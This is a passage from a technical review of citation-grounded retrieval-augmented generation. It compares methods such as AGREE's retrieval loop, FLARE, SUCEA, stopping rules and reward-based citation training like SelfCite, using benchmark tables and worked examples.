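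Prompting was a poor substitute for training. When told to refuse if the passages were insufficient, Llama 3 8B answered 1% of the ASQA questions and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 92%. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on passages they had altered to introduce flaws such as ambiguity or contradiction. Even leading models of the time made the right decision less than half the time when a task involved several documents. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning helped, but they found that training could improve selective refusal.

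Refusal applies to a whole answer, so it can discard useful material. A model trained with Trust-Align would probably decline the Wadlow question because no passage gives his height. AGREE's answer gives the correct height and marks it as unsupported. But users will miss that warning if they skip the list at the end of the answer, while they cannot overlook a refusal.

### Stated uncertainty

Models can also express doubt in words. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) sets out strict rules for scoring this. It divides a question into parts that the supplied text covers and parts that the text doesn't, and a judge model checks the response to each part. Any factual claim about an uncovered part counts as unsupported, even if it is true or hedged, as in "I don't know, but it is usually the battery". Changing the text's "may" to "will" also counts as adding an unsupported claim. The evaluation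 separately counts the covered parts that the model failed to answer, so a model can't get a good score by saying nothing.

These rules are stricter than AGREE's approach, which allows an unsupported claim if the model flags it. They would be easy to adapt. An evaluator could count unflagged claims on uncovered parts as misses and flagged claims on covered parts as false alarms.

Even when a model states its confidence honestly, that confidence does not show whether a statement has a source. A model may be justifiably confident about Wadlow's height without having a source for it. Stated confidence can also be uninformative. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 models and found that the grades they gave when asked did not indicate how strong the evidence for a clinical claim was. A separate estimator, trained on the models'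 internal activations to flag claims with weak evidence, did better, with a median ROC AUC of 69.2, where guessing gives 50, and a median accuracy of 70.6%.

That result measures trained claim-level flags directly, but it is modest. A plain text classifier did about as well, so the estimator was probably responding largely to how the claims were worded. It also flagged claims with weak evidence in the medical literature, rather than claims that a particular set of passages fails to support. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate AGREE's flags are.

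### Supported, refuted and ungrounded claims

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classify claims as supported, refuted or ungrounded. This separates claims that need correcting because a passage contradicts them from claims that need another search because no passage mentions them. Their method takes a finished claim and sorts the retrieved passages into a set that supports it and a set that refutes it, without training the language model. One test claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. Two revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627, so the first goes into the support set and the second into the refutation set.

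An entailment model gives each passage a probability *p*⁺ of supporting the claim, and the passage enters the support set if 1 − *p*⁺ is at most a threshold τ. AGREE used fixed thresholds, but here τ comes from *n* calibration claims whose supporting passages people have already marked. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each calibration claim, take the lowest value of 1 − *p*⁺ among its marked passages.
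2. Sort these *n* values from lowest to highest.
3. Set τ to the *k*-th value, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the error rate the developer will accept.

With 99 calibration claims and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If a new claim is drawn in the same way as the calibration claims, its lowest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. That value therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below τ, in which case the set contains a passage that actually supports the claim. The system calculates a separate threshold for the refutation set in the same way.

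This guarantee would limit false alarms if a system flagged every claim whose support set is empty. A claim that the retrieved passages do support would be flagged at most 10% of the time. However, the guarantee does not limit missed flags. When no passage supports a claim, the entailment model may still give a passage a high score by mistake, and the system would then fail to flag the claim.

Jenkins and Cardei tested the method on 2,000 claims from VitaminC, a dataset in which the same claim often has both supporting and refuting evidence. Coverage, the share of claims whose set contained the right kind of evidence, exceeded the target by at most 3.0 percentage points for support and 5.4 for refutation. On FEVER, whose claims differ from the calibration data, coverage fell up to 12.7 points below the target. A developer would therefore need calibration claims that resemble the system's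 real questions.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the final verdict of "supported" or "refuted", which depends on the quality of the entailment model. The VitaminC test can't measure that quality, because 803 of the 804 claims with a single correct verdict were supported, so a system that always answered "supported" would score 99.9% on them.

### False alarms from insufficient quotes

All these methods are meant to detect missing evidence, but a citation can also be missing or inadequate when the evidence is available. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang who led LongCite) found many such cases in medicine. They gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions and relevant sections of four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a verbatim quote to every clinical claim. The models had no special training for the task.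 A program checked that the quotes were genuine, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether they supported the claims.

Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the others had partial support. In one answer, the model advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote included the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

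Zhang and colleagues then had DeepSeek V4 Flash look for the missing evidence in the sections that each model had been given. It searched only for claims whose quotes left out some of the detail:

| Model | Claims | Not fully supported by their quotes | Evidence found in the supplied sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 414 | 316 (76%) |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 442 | 365 (83%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 131 | 92 (70%) |
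| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 259 | 47 (18%) |

With the recovered evidence included, 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims had full support. If a developer had flagged every claim whose quotes were insufficient, about three quarters of the flags on this model's answers would have been false alarms. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is low partly because many of its claims had no genuine quote, and the search skipped those claims.

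The share of false alarms would probably be lower in ordinary use, because real users also ask questions that the sources don't cover. Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions from the guidelines, so the relevant evidence always existed. The recovered evidence also depends on a single model's judgement. Two of the researchers checked 70 of its verdicts on quotes and largely agreed with them, but finding missing evidence in a long section is a different task. Some of the shortfall came from the instructions, since most models did better when the prompt required the quotes to support every point of a claim.

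AGREE cites whole passages, so it is less likely to cut off part of the evidence. But its model can still fail to cite a passage that supports a sentence, and the sentence is then listed as unsupported. A system could catch many of these errors by running an entailment model on each listed sentence and the passages already retrieved. AGREE skips this check and uses the listed sentences directly as search queries.

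## Retrieving evidence for unsupported statements at test time

AGREE's retrieval loop turns the list of unsupported statements into new searches. Ye and colleagues call it test-time adaptation, although the model's weights stay fixed and only the passages it reads change. It has six steps:

1. The retriever searches the corpus with the user's query, and the *k* best passages (five in AGREE's training examples) become the working set.
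2. The adapted model answers the query from the working set, cites passages and lists its unsupported statements.
3. The loop adds the cited passages to a list of passages to keep.
4. The retriever searches with the unsupported statements or, if there are none, with the query again.
5. The loop builds the next working set from the kept passages, followed by new ones that the model has not yet seen, and cuts it to *k*.
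6. The process returns to step 2 until the budget of four model calls runs out. The user gets the last answer.

The model writes each answer from scratch because Ye and colleagues found that this gave more fluent text than editing the previous answer. Each round produces a complete answer, so a developer can show users an early version while the loop continues, or lower the budget to save time.

Step 5 has two unwanted side effects. A cited passage keeps its place even if later answers no longer use it, so once the model has cited five different passages, there is no room for new ones. The remaining calls then only produce new answers from the same evidence. Also, a passage that the model read but didn't cite can never be used again, so if the model flags a statement that such a passage supports, the loop excludes the evidence for that statement.

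AGREE's loop makes all four calls on every query and returns the last answer, even if an earlier one had fewer unsupported statements. It flags statements that still lack support at the end, but doesn't remove or rewrite them. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) evaluates a system that filters claims by how well the evidence supports them. When its agent has finished searching, the system scores each claim against all the evidence found and keeps only those above a threshold set on calibration examples.

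### Four rounds on one question

Ye and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question from Natural Questions about where the largest recorded wave occurred. They print text-bison's answer without the loop and its final answer with the loop, but not the intermediate answers, so the account of the middle rounds here is reconstructed from the algorithm.

In the first round, the retriever searches with the question and finds a passage about the 1958 earthquake and megatsunami in Lituya Bay. The printed extract mentions that this was the bay's first megatsunami with sufficient data, but not that the wave set a record. The model answers the question without a citation, writing that the largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska. It then adds a cited sentence about the data from 1958, which does not answer the question.

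In the second round, the loop keeps the cited passage and searches with the unsupported sentence. This sentence differs from the question mainly by naming a place, which makes it a much more specific query. In this round or a later one, the search finds passages from the Wikipedia articles on tsunamis and megatsunamis. The tsunami passage describes a landslide in Lituya Bay that caused a 524-metre wave, the highest ever recorded.

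If a remaining round begins with no flagged sentences, the retriever uses the original question again. The final answer cites the tsunami passage for the location and the megatsunami passage for the landslide that caused the wave. The location was correct from the start, but the loop improved the support for the answer and added some detail about the cause.

### Gains and cost

The table compares the tuned models of 2023 with and without the loop.

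| Test set | Base model | Correctness, tuned | Correctness, with loop | Citation recall, tuned | Citation recall, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | text-bison | 50.0 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 | 47.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 62.0 |
| StrategyQA | text-bison | 74.1 | 74.9 | 33.4 | 39.2 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 2 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 25.5 | 30.2 |
| ASQA | text-bison | 39.5 | 40.9 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
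| ASQA | Llama 2 | 35.7 | 39.4 | 50.2 | 64.0 |
| QAMPARI | text-bison | 20.1 | 20.9 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| QAMPARI | Llama 2 | 17.1 | 17.9 | 40.4 | 51.4 |
| Enterprise | text-bison | – | – | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| Enterprise | Llama 2 | – | – | 50.6 | 50.4 |

Citation recall rose in nine of the ten comparisons, by an average of about four points for text-bison and eight for Llama 2. Correctness rose in seven of eight, by up to 3.7 points. Fine-tuning alone had barely changed correctness, but the loop can bring in facts that the first search missed.

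Citation recall fell only for Llama 2 on the Enterprise set, from 50.6 to 50.4. Ye and colleagues don't explain the drop. A customer-support corpus may contain only a few passages on each topic, in which case further searches would find little of use.

The loop quadruples the average number of tokens the language model processes per query, from 1,210 to 4,840. Few-shot prompting takes 2,800. The loop also makes the user wait longer for the final answer, because the calls have to run one after another. However, Llama 2 13B with the loop slightly exceeded the citation recall of a prompted Llama 2 70B on ASQA (64.0 against 62.9) while using about a third of the computation, roughly estimated as parameters times tokens.

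A developer could instead use four calls to generate four answers and keep the one with the best citations. In ALCE, this raised ChatGPT's measured citation recall on ASQA by 11 points, more than the 7.3 points that text-bison gained from the loop. But this method needs an entailment model for every query, and it didn't improve correctness because all four answers came from the same passages.

### Flags or more reading

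In the loop, the model's unsupported statements become search queries, but the model also reads more passages, keeps the ones it cited and gets four attempts at the answer. Ye and colleagues compare only the whole loop with no loop, so their experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from flagging unsupported statements.

The citation scores suggest that only a minority of the first answers may have contained a flagged sentence. By the estimate in the previous section, which divides recall by precision, text-bison without the loop left about 7% of its ASQA sentences uncited. The prompt asks for three to five sentences, so one flagged sentence makes up at least a fifth of an answer, and at most about a third of the first answers can have contained one. For the rest, the loop searched with the original question again and moved further down the same ranking.

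With the loop, the uncited share on ASQA fell from about 6.5% to 5%, while citation recall rose by 7.3 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from replacing bad citations with good ones, but the flags don't mark badly cited sentences. Llama 2's results on StrategyQA fit the intended mechanism better, because the uncited share fell from about 27% to 19%. These are rough estimates, and a search for one flagged sentence can also find passages that support neighbouring sentences.

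ALCE provides some evidence on the effect of reading more passages by itself. In AGREE's loop, the model can read up to 20 different passages over four calls. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of passages given to GPT-4 at once from five to 20, its correctness on ASQA rose from 41.3 to 44.4 and its citation recall from 68.5 to 73.0. For a version of ChatGPT with a longer context, correctness stayed at 36.1 and citation recall fell from 76.2 to 73.7. More passages alone can therefore produce gains of roughly this size, but only in a model that can use them. Weaker models may benefit from reading five at a time and carrying over the useful ones, whatever the source of the queries.

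A direct control would run the same loop, with the same budget and rule for keeping passages, but always search with the original question. The difference in results between the two versions would measure the contribution of the flags. Another version could search with randomly chosen sentences from the answer, to test whether the flagged sentences make better queries than the rest.

### Searching with a false sentence

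Suppose the model had placed the largest recorded wave at Nazaré in Portugal, which is famous for the largest waves anyone has surfed. A search with that sentence would find pages about Nazaré's giant waves, many with similar wording, and the model might cite one of them. The reader would then see a citation instead of a warning. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible but incorrect citation can make an unsupported statement more convincing.

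Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe this risk in FLARE, a system that drafts one sentence at a time and can use the draft as a search query. They found that a draft of the next sentence was a much better query than the text before it, which supports AGREE's general approach. But if the draft contains an error, such as Joe Biden attending the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware, the search may return misleading text about the wrong university.

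FLARE has two remedies. It can delete the words the model gave a low probability, which removes the doubtful name from the query, or it can have another model turn those words into a question, such as which university Biden attended. RARR's earlier peach example also supported using neutral questions. AGREE could easily adopt the question method, but deletion would be harder because AGREE flags whole sentences rather than specific words.

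#### Distraction by retrieved text

Even retrieved text on the right topic can mislead a model. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) compares biomedical classifiers' verdicts on health claims with and without abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The classifiers judged whether each claim was supported, contradicted or unaddressed. For the three classifiers examined in detail, adding the abstracts turned correct verdicts into wrong ones at a rate of about 28%, and wrong verdicts into correct ones at a rate of only 14% to 16%.

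The classifiers' average macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three verdicts) was 0.55 on claims alone. It rose to 0.69 with the reference evidence but fell to 0.39 with the retrieved abstracts. The abstracts helped with claims taken from biomedical research but hurt with many public-health claims, which often depend on news reports or official guidance that PubMed doesn't contain. Repeatedly searching an unsuitable corpus is therefore likely to add distracting evidence.

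This was a test of classifiers, and language models that gave only a verdict scored about the same with the abstracts (0.34) as without them (0.33). The test also mixed true and false claims, so it doesn't separately measure the risk of searching with a false claim.

#### Rewriting a claim into a better query

A statement can also be a bad query because it lacks the words that its source uses. *SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a fact-checking system. The system breaks a claim into parts and rewrites each part to make sense on its own. It searches with each part, has a language model rewrite the part using the retrieved passages as hints, and searches again. The model then judges the original claim against the best evidence.

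One claim described *Sons and Lovers* as its writer's third novel but did not name the writer. The first search found a general passage about the book that gave the name D. H. Lawrence. The second search included his name and found a passage that described the book as Lawrence's third published novel.

The rewriting step may even correct the claim. One false claim, that critics attacked the novel *Sister Carrie* for taking the Lord's title in vain, came from a source with nearly the opposite complaint, that the book never mentions God's name. The model is instructed to fix such errors in the query, which makes the source easier to find. Changing the query is safe because the system still judges the original claim. Separating the query from the claim would also be useful for AGREE, since a corrected query would be less likely to retrieve text that repeats the mistake.

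Liu and colleagues tested SUCEA on 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, which players of a game had written to deceive others. With Llama 3.1 70B and a retriever that compares meanings, as AGREE's does, SUCEA raised the share of claims with a correct passage in the top five results from 36.0% to 47.5% and fact-checking accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%. Retrieval remained poor on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims not written to deceive, where the share with a correct passage in the top ten rose from 11.7% to 16.4%.

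An ablation measured how much the rewriting itself contributed. The figures are the percentage of FoolMeTwice claims with a correct passage in the top ten:

| Version | Llama 3.1 70B, word matching | Llama 3.1 70B, meaning | GPT-4o-mini, word matching | GPT-4o-mini, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 34.5 | 51.0 | 33.5 | 54.0 |
| No rewriting | 28.5 | 49.5 | 26.0 | 53.0 |
| Rewriting without retrieved hints | 26.5 | 50.5 | 25.0 | 51.5 |

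Rewriting with hints helped a lot when the retriever matched words, but added only 1 or 1.5 points (two or three claims out of 200) when it compared meanings. Without hints, rewriting did no better than leaving the claims alone in three of the four columns. AGREE would probably benefit more from the earlier step of making each sentence stand on its own, since a flagged sentence such as "It closed in 1952" is a nearly useless query until someone adds the name of the railway.

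Rewriting also introduces errors. In a check of 50 rewritten claims, Liu and colleagues found invented content in 6%. In some of the failures they examined, the model added facts from its memory, which misdirected the search, or put everything it had retrieved into the query.

### Other triggers for a search

AGREE waits for a complete answer before it searches again. FLARE checks each sentence as the model writes it. The model drafts the next sentence, *ŝₜ*, without consulting any passages, and FLARE applies this rule:

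- If every token of *ŝₜ* has a probability of at least θ, FLARE accepts the sentence as it is.
- Otherwise it searches, and the model writes the sentence again with the retrieved passages in front of it.

At θ = 0 FLARE never searches, and at θ = 1 it searches for nearly every sentence. The method needs no training. Jiang and colleagues tested it with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on four tasks, including ASQA and StrategyQA, and reported that it did better than or about as well as the other retrieval methods on all four.

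FLARE searches when the model assigns a low probability to its words, which isn't the same as the words lacking support. If the model assigned a high probability to Robert Wadlow's height, FLARE wouldn't search, whereas AGREE would flag the sentence and look for a source. A token can also have a low probability only because several wordings would work equally well. An advantage of FLARE is that it fixes a sentence before the model builds further sentences on it.

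Some models learn to request a search. Self-RAG, which labels its own sentences for support, also has special tokens that trigger retrieval while it writes. The request can be a prompted action too. In an ALCE variant called InlineSearch, Gao and colleagues let ChatGPT choose at each step between searching with a query of its own, writing a cited statement and finishing. They compared it with the basic prompt, which supplies five passages at the start:

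| Questions | Correctness, passages first | Correctness, searching while writing | Citation recall, passages first | Citation recall, searching while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 32.4 | 73.6 | 58.3 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 17.2 | 20.5 | 14.9 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 51.1 | 45.6 |

Searching while writing, as InlineSearch does, lowered citation recall on all three datasets and correctness on two. After reading the outputs, Gao and colleagues concluded that it is hard to ask a detailed question before seeing any passages. AGREE avoids this difficulty because its model receives five passages before its first follow-up search. The comparison also put InlineSearch at a disadvantage. Each search showed the model only one passage, which disappeared after the next action, so the model could never compare sources. This version of ChatGPT also had not been trained to search.

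Search-R1 learned a policy for combining reasoning with calls to a search engine through reinforcement learning, i.e. from rewards for what it did instead of examples to imitate. Luo (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter version in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*. The model reasons about the question, writes a query, reads three Wikipedia passages and decides whether to search again or answer, with a limit of four searches. AGREE's loop has to search with a sentence from a draft answer, but Search-R1 can write a neutral question or look for an intermediate fact that would never appear in the answer.

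### When to stop

AGREE could stop as soon as the model flags nothing. By the estimate above, at least two thirds of text-bison's first answers on ASQA had no flags, so this rule would cut the average from four calls to two or fewer. However, another published example shows why the loop carries on. Asked who played the Weasley brothers in the *Harry Potter* films, the tuned model named only the twins James and Oliver Phelps, with a correct citation. Further searches with the question found a passage about Chris Rankin, who played Percy, and the model added him. A rule based on flags would have stopped before that, because flags mark unsupported statements and not missing ones. (Even the final answer leaves out Rupert Grint, who played Ron.)

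The benefit of each extra search also shrinks quickly. Luo tested Search-R1's passages after every search on 200 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers usually depend on several articles. The answering model was right on 18.5% of the questions with no search, then on 34.0%, 43.0%, 46.0% and 47.0% after one to four searches. An ideal rule would still stop at different points for different questions. More than a quarter of Search-R1's searches (143 of 523) came when it already had enough to give the right answer. On 60 questions the extra searches were merely wasted, but on ten the model would have been right earlier and ended up wrong.

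Deciding when to stop searching proved difficult. Luo trained a small model to judge after each search whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, to list what was missing. On 800 new questions, the number of searches fell by 3.7%, from 2,081 to 2,004, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. The model stopped 69 searches early, and in 27 of those cases the evidence did not yet lead to the right answer. It had been right 91% of the time on the validation questions, but it had stopped at only 11 points there, far too few for a reliable estimate. Running the model also takes computation, so the small reduction in searches may not reduce the total computation.

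A preliminary experiment on judges that decide when to stop searching is more directly relevant to AGREE. A judge trained only to say yes or no ranked stopping points better than an untrained judge, but it wrongly decided to stop 99 times, and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. Because one mistaken "yes" ends the search, a few errors can lower accuracy considerably. A judge that also had to name the missing information made 24 such errors, and accuracy recovered to 35.5%. Training a model to list gaps, as AGREE does, may therefore help it to recognise when it has enough evidence, although the judge that named missing information was not a clear improvement on the untrained one.

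Other recent systems rely on different signals:

- *Stop-RAG* (2025) trains a separate network to estimate the value of stopping now compared with continuing, and reports better results on questions that need several steps.
- *TASR* (2026) needs no training of the language model. It adds one passage per round and stops when the model repeats its previous short answer with a large enough margin over the alternatives, or after five rounds.
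- *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) adds a second way to stop. Its agent can declare that the question has no reliable answer within the search limit, instead of continuing to look.

TASR's rule would not transfer easily to AGREE, because two paragraphs written from scratch rarely match word for word. AGREE could compare the cited passages instead, and it could safely stop searching once five cited passages fill the working set. The option to declare failure would suit flagged statements that no source in the corpus covers.

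*HALT* (2026) criticises most stopping signals for measuring confidence or sufficiency over the answer as a whole. Such a signal can't distinguish a search that found one strong fact from a search that covered every step of the question. The search may then stop too early and miss a necessary step, or continue too long and bring in distracting text. AGREE flags individual sentences, so its flags could in principle provide a more detailed signal. But on ASQA they covered at most about a fifth of the sentences without a valid citation, which is too few to decide when a search is complete.

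### Whether new evidence changes the answer

These searches help only if the model uses what they find. *Why Didn't It Check?* tested this step in August 2026 by replaying Qwen3-32B's own unsupported claims with different evidence. Each task gave the model a table of five candidates with one relevant value missing. The instructions said that a missing value meant unknown, and the model could look it up with one call. In 33 of 512 responses, the model skipped the call and named a candidate as established anyway.

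The experiment then restored the exact state after each of these 33 claims and continued from it in three ways:

| Response to the look-up | Result |
|---|---|
| evidence against the claim | the model withdrew 33 of 33 claims |
| evidence for the claim | the model kept 33 of 33 claims |
| no information | the model withdrew 0 of 33 claims |

The three responses had the same format and length and differed only in one character, a code whose meaning changed from task to task. A second attempt without new information therefore repaired nothing, and repairs depended on the content of the evidence. AGREE's evaluation has no such control for the effect of trying again.

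With only 33 cases, the true repair rate could be somewhat below 100% (the lower 95% bound is 91%). More importantly, the evidence in these tasks was decisive and easy to read. A search engine may return irrelevant, incomplete or wrong passages, and the model has to recognise which ones settle the question. The replay also tested only whether the model withdraws or keeps a claim it has already made, but AGREE's model sometimes has to add an answer it had left out, such as the actor who played Percy Weasley.

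The same study also generated 512 responses with a second model, Gemma 4 31B, using that model's own prompt format. Gemma looked up the missing value every time and never made an unsupported claim, so there was nothing to repair. The two set-ups differed in prompt and tool format as well as in model, and both used the sampling settings recommended for Qwen, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The benefit of a repair loop evidently depends on how often a set-up answers without checking.

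## Training citations with rewards instead of examples

AGREE trains only on the best of four sampled answers, and its objective does not single out citations the model should not make. By the earlier estimate, about 28% of the tuned text-bison's sentences on ASQA still had a citation that did not support them.

Preference training and reinforcement learning let a model learn from bad citations as well as good ones. Preference training compares good examples with bad ones, which a weaker model wrote in FRONT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The methods below mostly score what the model itself writes.

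### Rewards for facts, sentences and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's measures into rewards for Llama 2 7B. (This Huang is not the one who led FRONT.) The rewards apply at three levels:

| Unit | Reward | Token that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| each key fact in the reference answer | +0.2 if the answer contains it, −0.2 if not | the last token of the answer |
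| each sentence | +0.2 if its cited passages together support it, −0.2 if not | the last token of the sentence |
| each citation | +0.2 if it helps to support its sentence, −0.2 if not | the closing bracket of the citation |

An entailment model judges the sentences and citations. Attaching each reward to a particular token identifies which citation caused a low reward. With a single score for the whole answer, the training algorithm would have to infer this from many examples.

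The Tarnbeck railway example shows which answers these rewards favour. Suppose the reference answer to why the railway closed contains two key facts, the closure in 1952 and the quarry's switch to lorries. Answers A and B are from the earlier example. Answer C has two cited sentences, one about the closure in 1952 and one about the quarry's use of lorries from 1946.

| Answer | Key facts | Sentences | Citations | Total |
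|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (both facts, but only one sentence cited) | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| B (three cited sentences, no reason for the closure) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 1.2 |
| C (both facts, both cited) | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 1.2 |
| C with a cited sentence about the footpath | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 1.6 |

B scores higher than A even with a reward for correctness, and C only ties with B. AGREE's average favours leaving out weak sentences. These rewards are sums, so they also favour adding easy ones. Adding a supported sentence with one good citation raises the reward by 0.4, as much as adding a missing key fact.

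Training had up to three stages. Llama 2 7B rarely cited anything when prompted, so Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on ChatGPT answers that included citations. They then used rejection sampling, which uses the rewards to build better examples. The model writes two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers, and the sampling procedure keeps the eight highest-scoring results out of 16, repeating this until the answers are complete. The model then trains on the highest-scoring answer, so it is still learning by imitation.

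The last stage was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO. The reward for token *t* is

*rₜ* = (rewards attached to token *t*) − β · log(*M*(*yₜ*) / *M*₀(*yₜ*))

Here *M*(*yₜ*) is the probability that the model now gives the token, and *M*₀(*yₜ*) is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term discourages the model from changing too much during this stage, much as sampling from the base model does in AGREE.

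The table gives results for different combinations of these stages, all of which begin with ChatGPT's answers:

| Further training | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| best of 16 whole answers | 38.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 11.6 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
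| selection at every sentence | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| reinforcement learning | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| selection at every sentence, then reinforcement learning | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Choosing the best of 16 whole answers, which is similar to AGREE's procedure, barely changed the citations on ASQA. Selecting at every sentence helped more on both datasets. Reinforcement learning alone raised citation precision by about four to five points but recall by only about 1.5, as one would expect if it mainly removes bad citations. None of these methods helped much on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists.

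The scores probably overstate the gain, as with AGREE, because the same kind of entailment model produced both the rewards and the scores. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model had not trained on, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, again by an automatic measure.

### A reward from removing the evidence

The *SelfCite* method needs no entailment model. Its reward comes from the language model's own probabilities when parts of the source text are missing. Let *r* be a statement, *C* the full source text and *E* the sentences that the statement cites. If the citation is necessary, the model should be less likely to write *r* once *E* is gone:

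necessity = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

If the citation is sufficient, the model should be about as likely to write *r* from *E* alone:

sufficiency = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

The reward is the sum of the two. The term log *p*(*r* | *C*) appears once with each sign and cancels, which leaves

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose that a text about the Tarnbeck railway has four sentences. The first gives its opening in 1889, the second its closure in 1952, the third describes the footpath and the fourth the quarry's lorries. The model writes that the railway ran for 63 years, a statement to which it gives a probability of 0.40 when it has the whole text. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, four possible citations score as follows:

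| Cited sentences | *p* from the cited sentences alone | *p* from the rest of the text | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 3.69 | −0.11 | 3.58 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 3.69 | −0.08 | 3.61 |
| all four | 0.40 | 0.009 | 3.79 | 0 | 3.79 |

The first row shows why the reward needs both terms. The model can't work out the 63 years without the opening year, so sentence 1 is necessary, but it is far from sufficient. Unlike AGREE's labelling, this reward can account for two sentences supporting a statement together.

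The last two rows show a weakness in the formula, which has no penalty for length. An irrelevant sentence can therefore raise the reward slightly if it makes the statement even a little more likely. The reward is also less informative when the text states the same fact twice or the model already knows it, because removing the cited sentence then makes little difference.

#### From choosing citations to learning them

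*SelfCite* starts from LongCite-8B. For each statement in a finished answer, the model samples ten sets of citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sets of more than 384 tokens are excluded, unless the set is a single sentence. In one example, the correct citations for a statement were sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model's ordinary output missed 302 and wrongly included 305. It received a reward of 0.547, compared with 0.578 for the correct set.

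Sampling ten citation sets for every statement is slow, so the researchers also trained the model to choose better citations on the first attempt. They took 2,000 texts and questions from LongCite's training data, without the answers, and had the model write its own. Each answer has two versions with the same wording. The preferred version has the best of the ten citation sets for each statement, and the rejected version has the original citations.

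The results are from LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o is the judge:

| Version | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B, retested | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| preference training and best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

Preference training matched the gain from sampling without the extra work for each answer. Correctness hardly changed (69.6 before, 69.8 after). For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Citations service, which launched in January 2025 and runs on a much larger model, scored 81.3.

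The judge wasn't used to produce the rewards, so these gains are better evidence than gains measured by the model that was. They don't show how the method would work with retrieval, because the benchmark always supplies the source text. Longer citations explain only part of the improvement. With a limit of 256 tokens, best-of-ten citations were about as long as the original ones, and F1 on the HotpotQA questions still rose from 64.1 to 66.4. It reached 68.8 with the usual limit.

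A further experiment on HotpotQA tests directly whether imitation is enough. The researchers fine-tuned one model to copy the best-of-ten answers and trained another to prefer them:

| Training | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| copying the improved answers | 68.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| preferring them to the originals | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 |

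Copying good examples raised recall almost as much as preference training did, but only preference training raised precision. The model evidently learned to add missing citations from good examples alone, but needed bad examples to learn which citations to leave out. This is one experiment on one dataset, but the result is consistent with the effect of reinforcement learning on Llama 2.

The bad examples have to be realistic. When the researchers made them by randomly moving correct citations a few sentences away, F1 fell to about 42, far below the untrained score. They suggest that random shifts don't resemble the mistakes the model makes.

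LongCite-8B had learned from another model's annotations, so the researchers also tried starting without any. They added citations to 11,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B using ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's influence on an answer by removing random parts of the text. A model trained on these answers scored 65.7. Preference training and sampling raised the score to 71.5, still below LongCite-8B's original 73.8.

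### Longer citations, copied text and missing content

The weakness in *SelfCite*'s formula harmed training. The best of ten citation sets tends to be slightly longer than the original, so a model can learn to prefer long citations to accurate ones. In a first version of the preference training, average citation length rose from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9 to 62.9, and F1 fell to 60.5.

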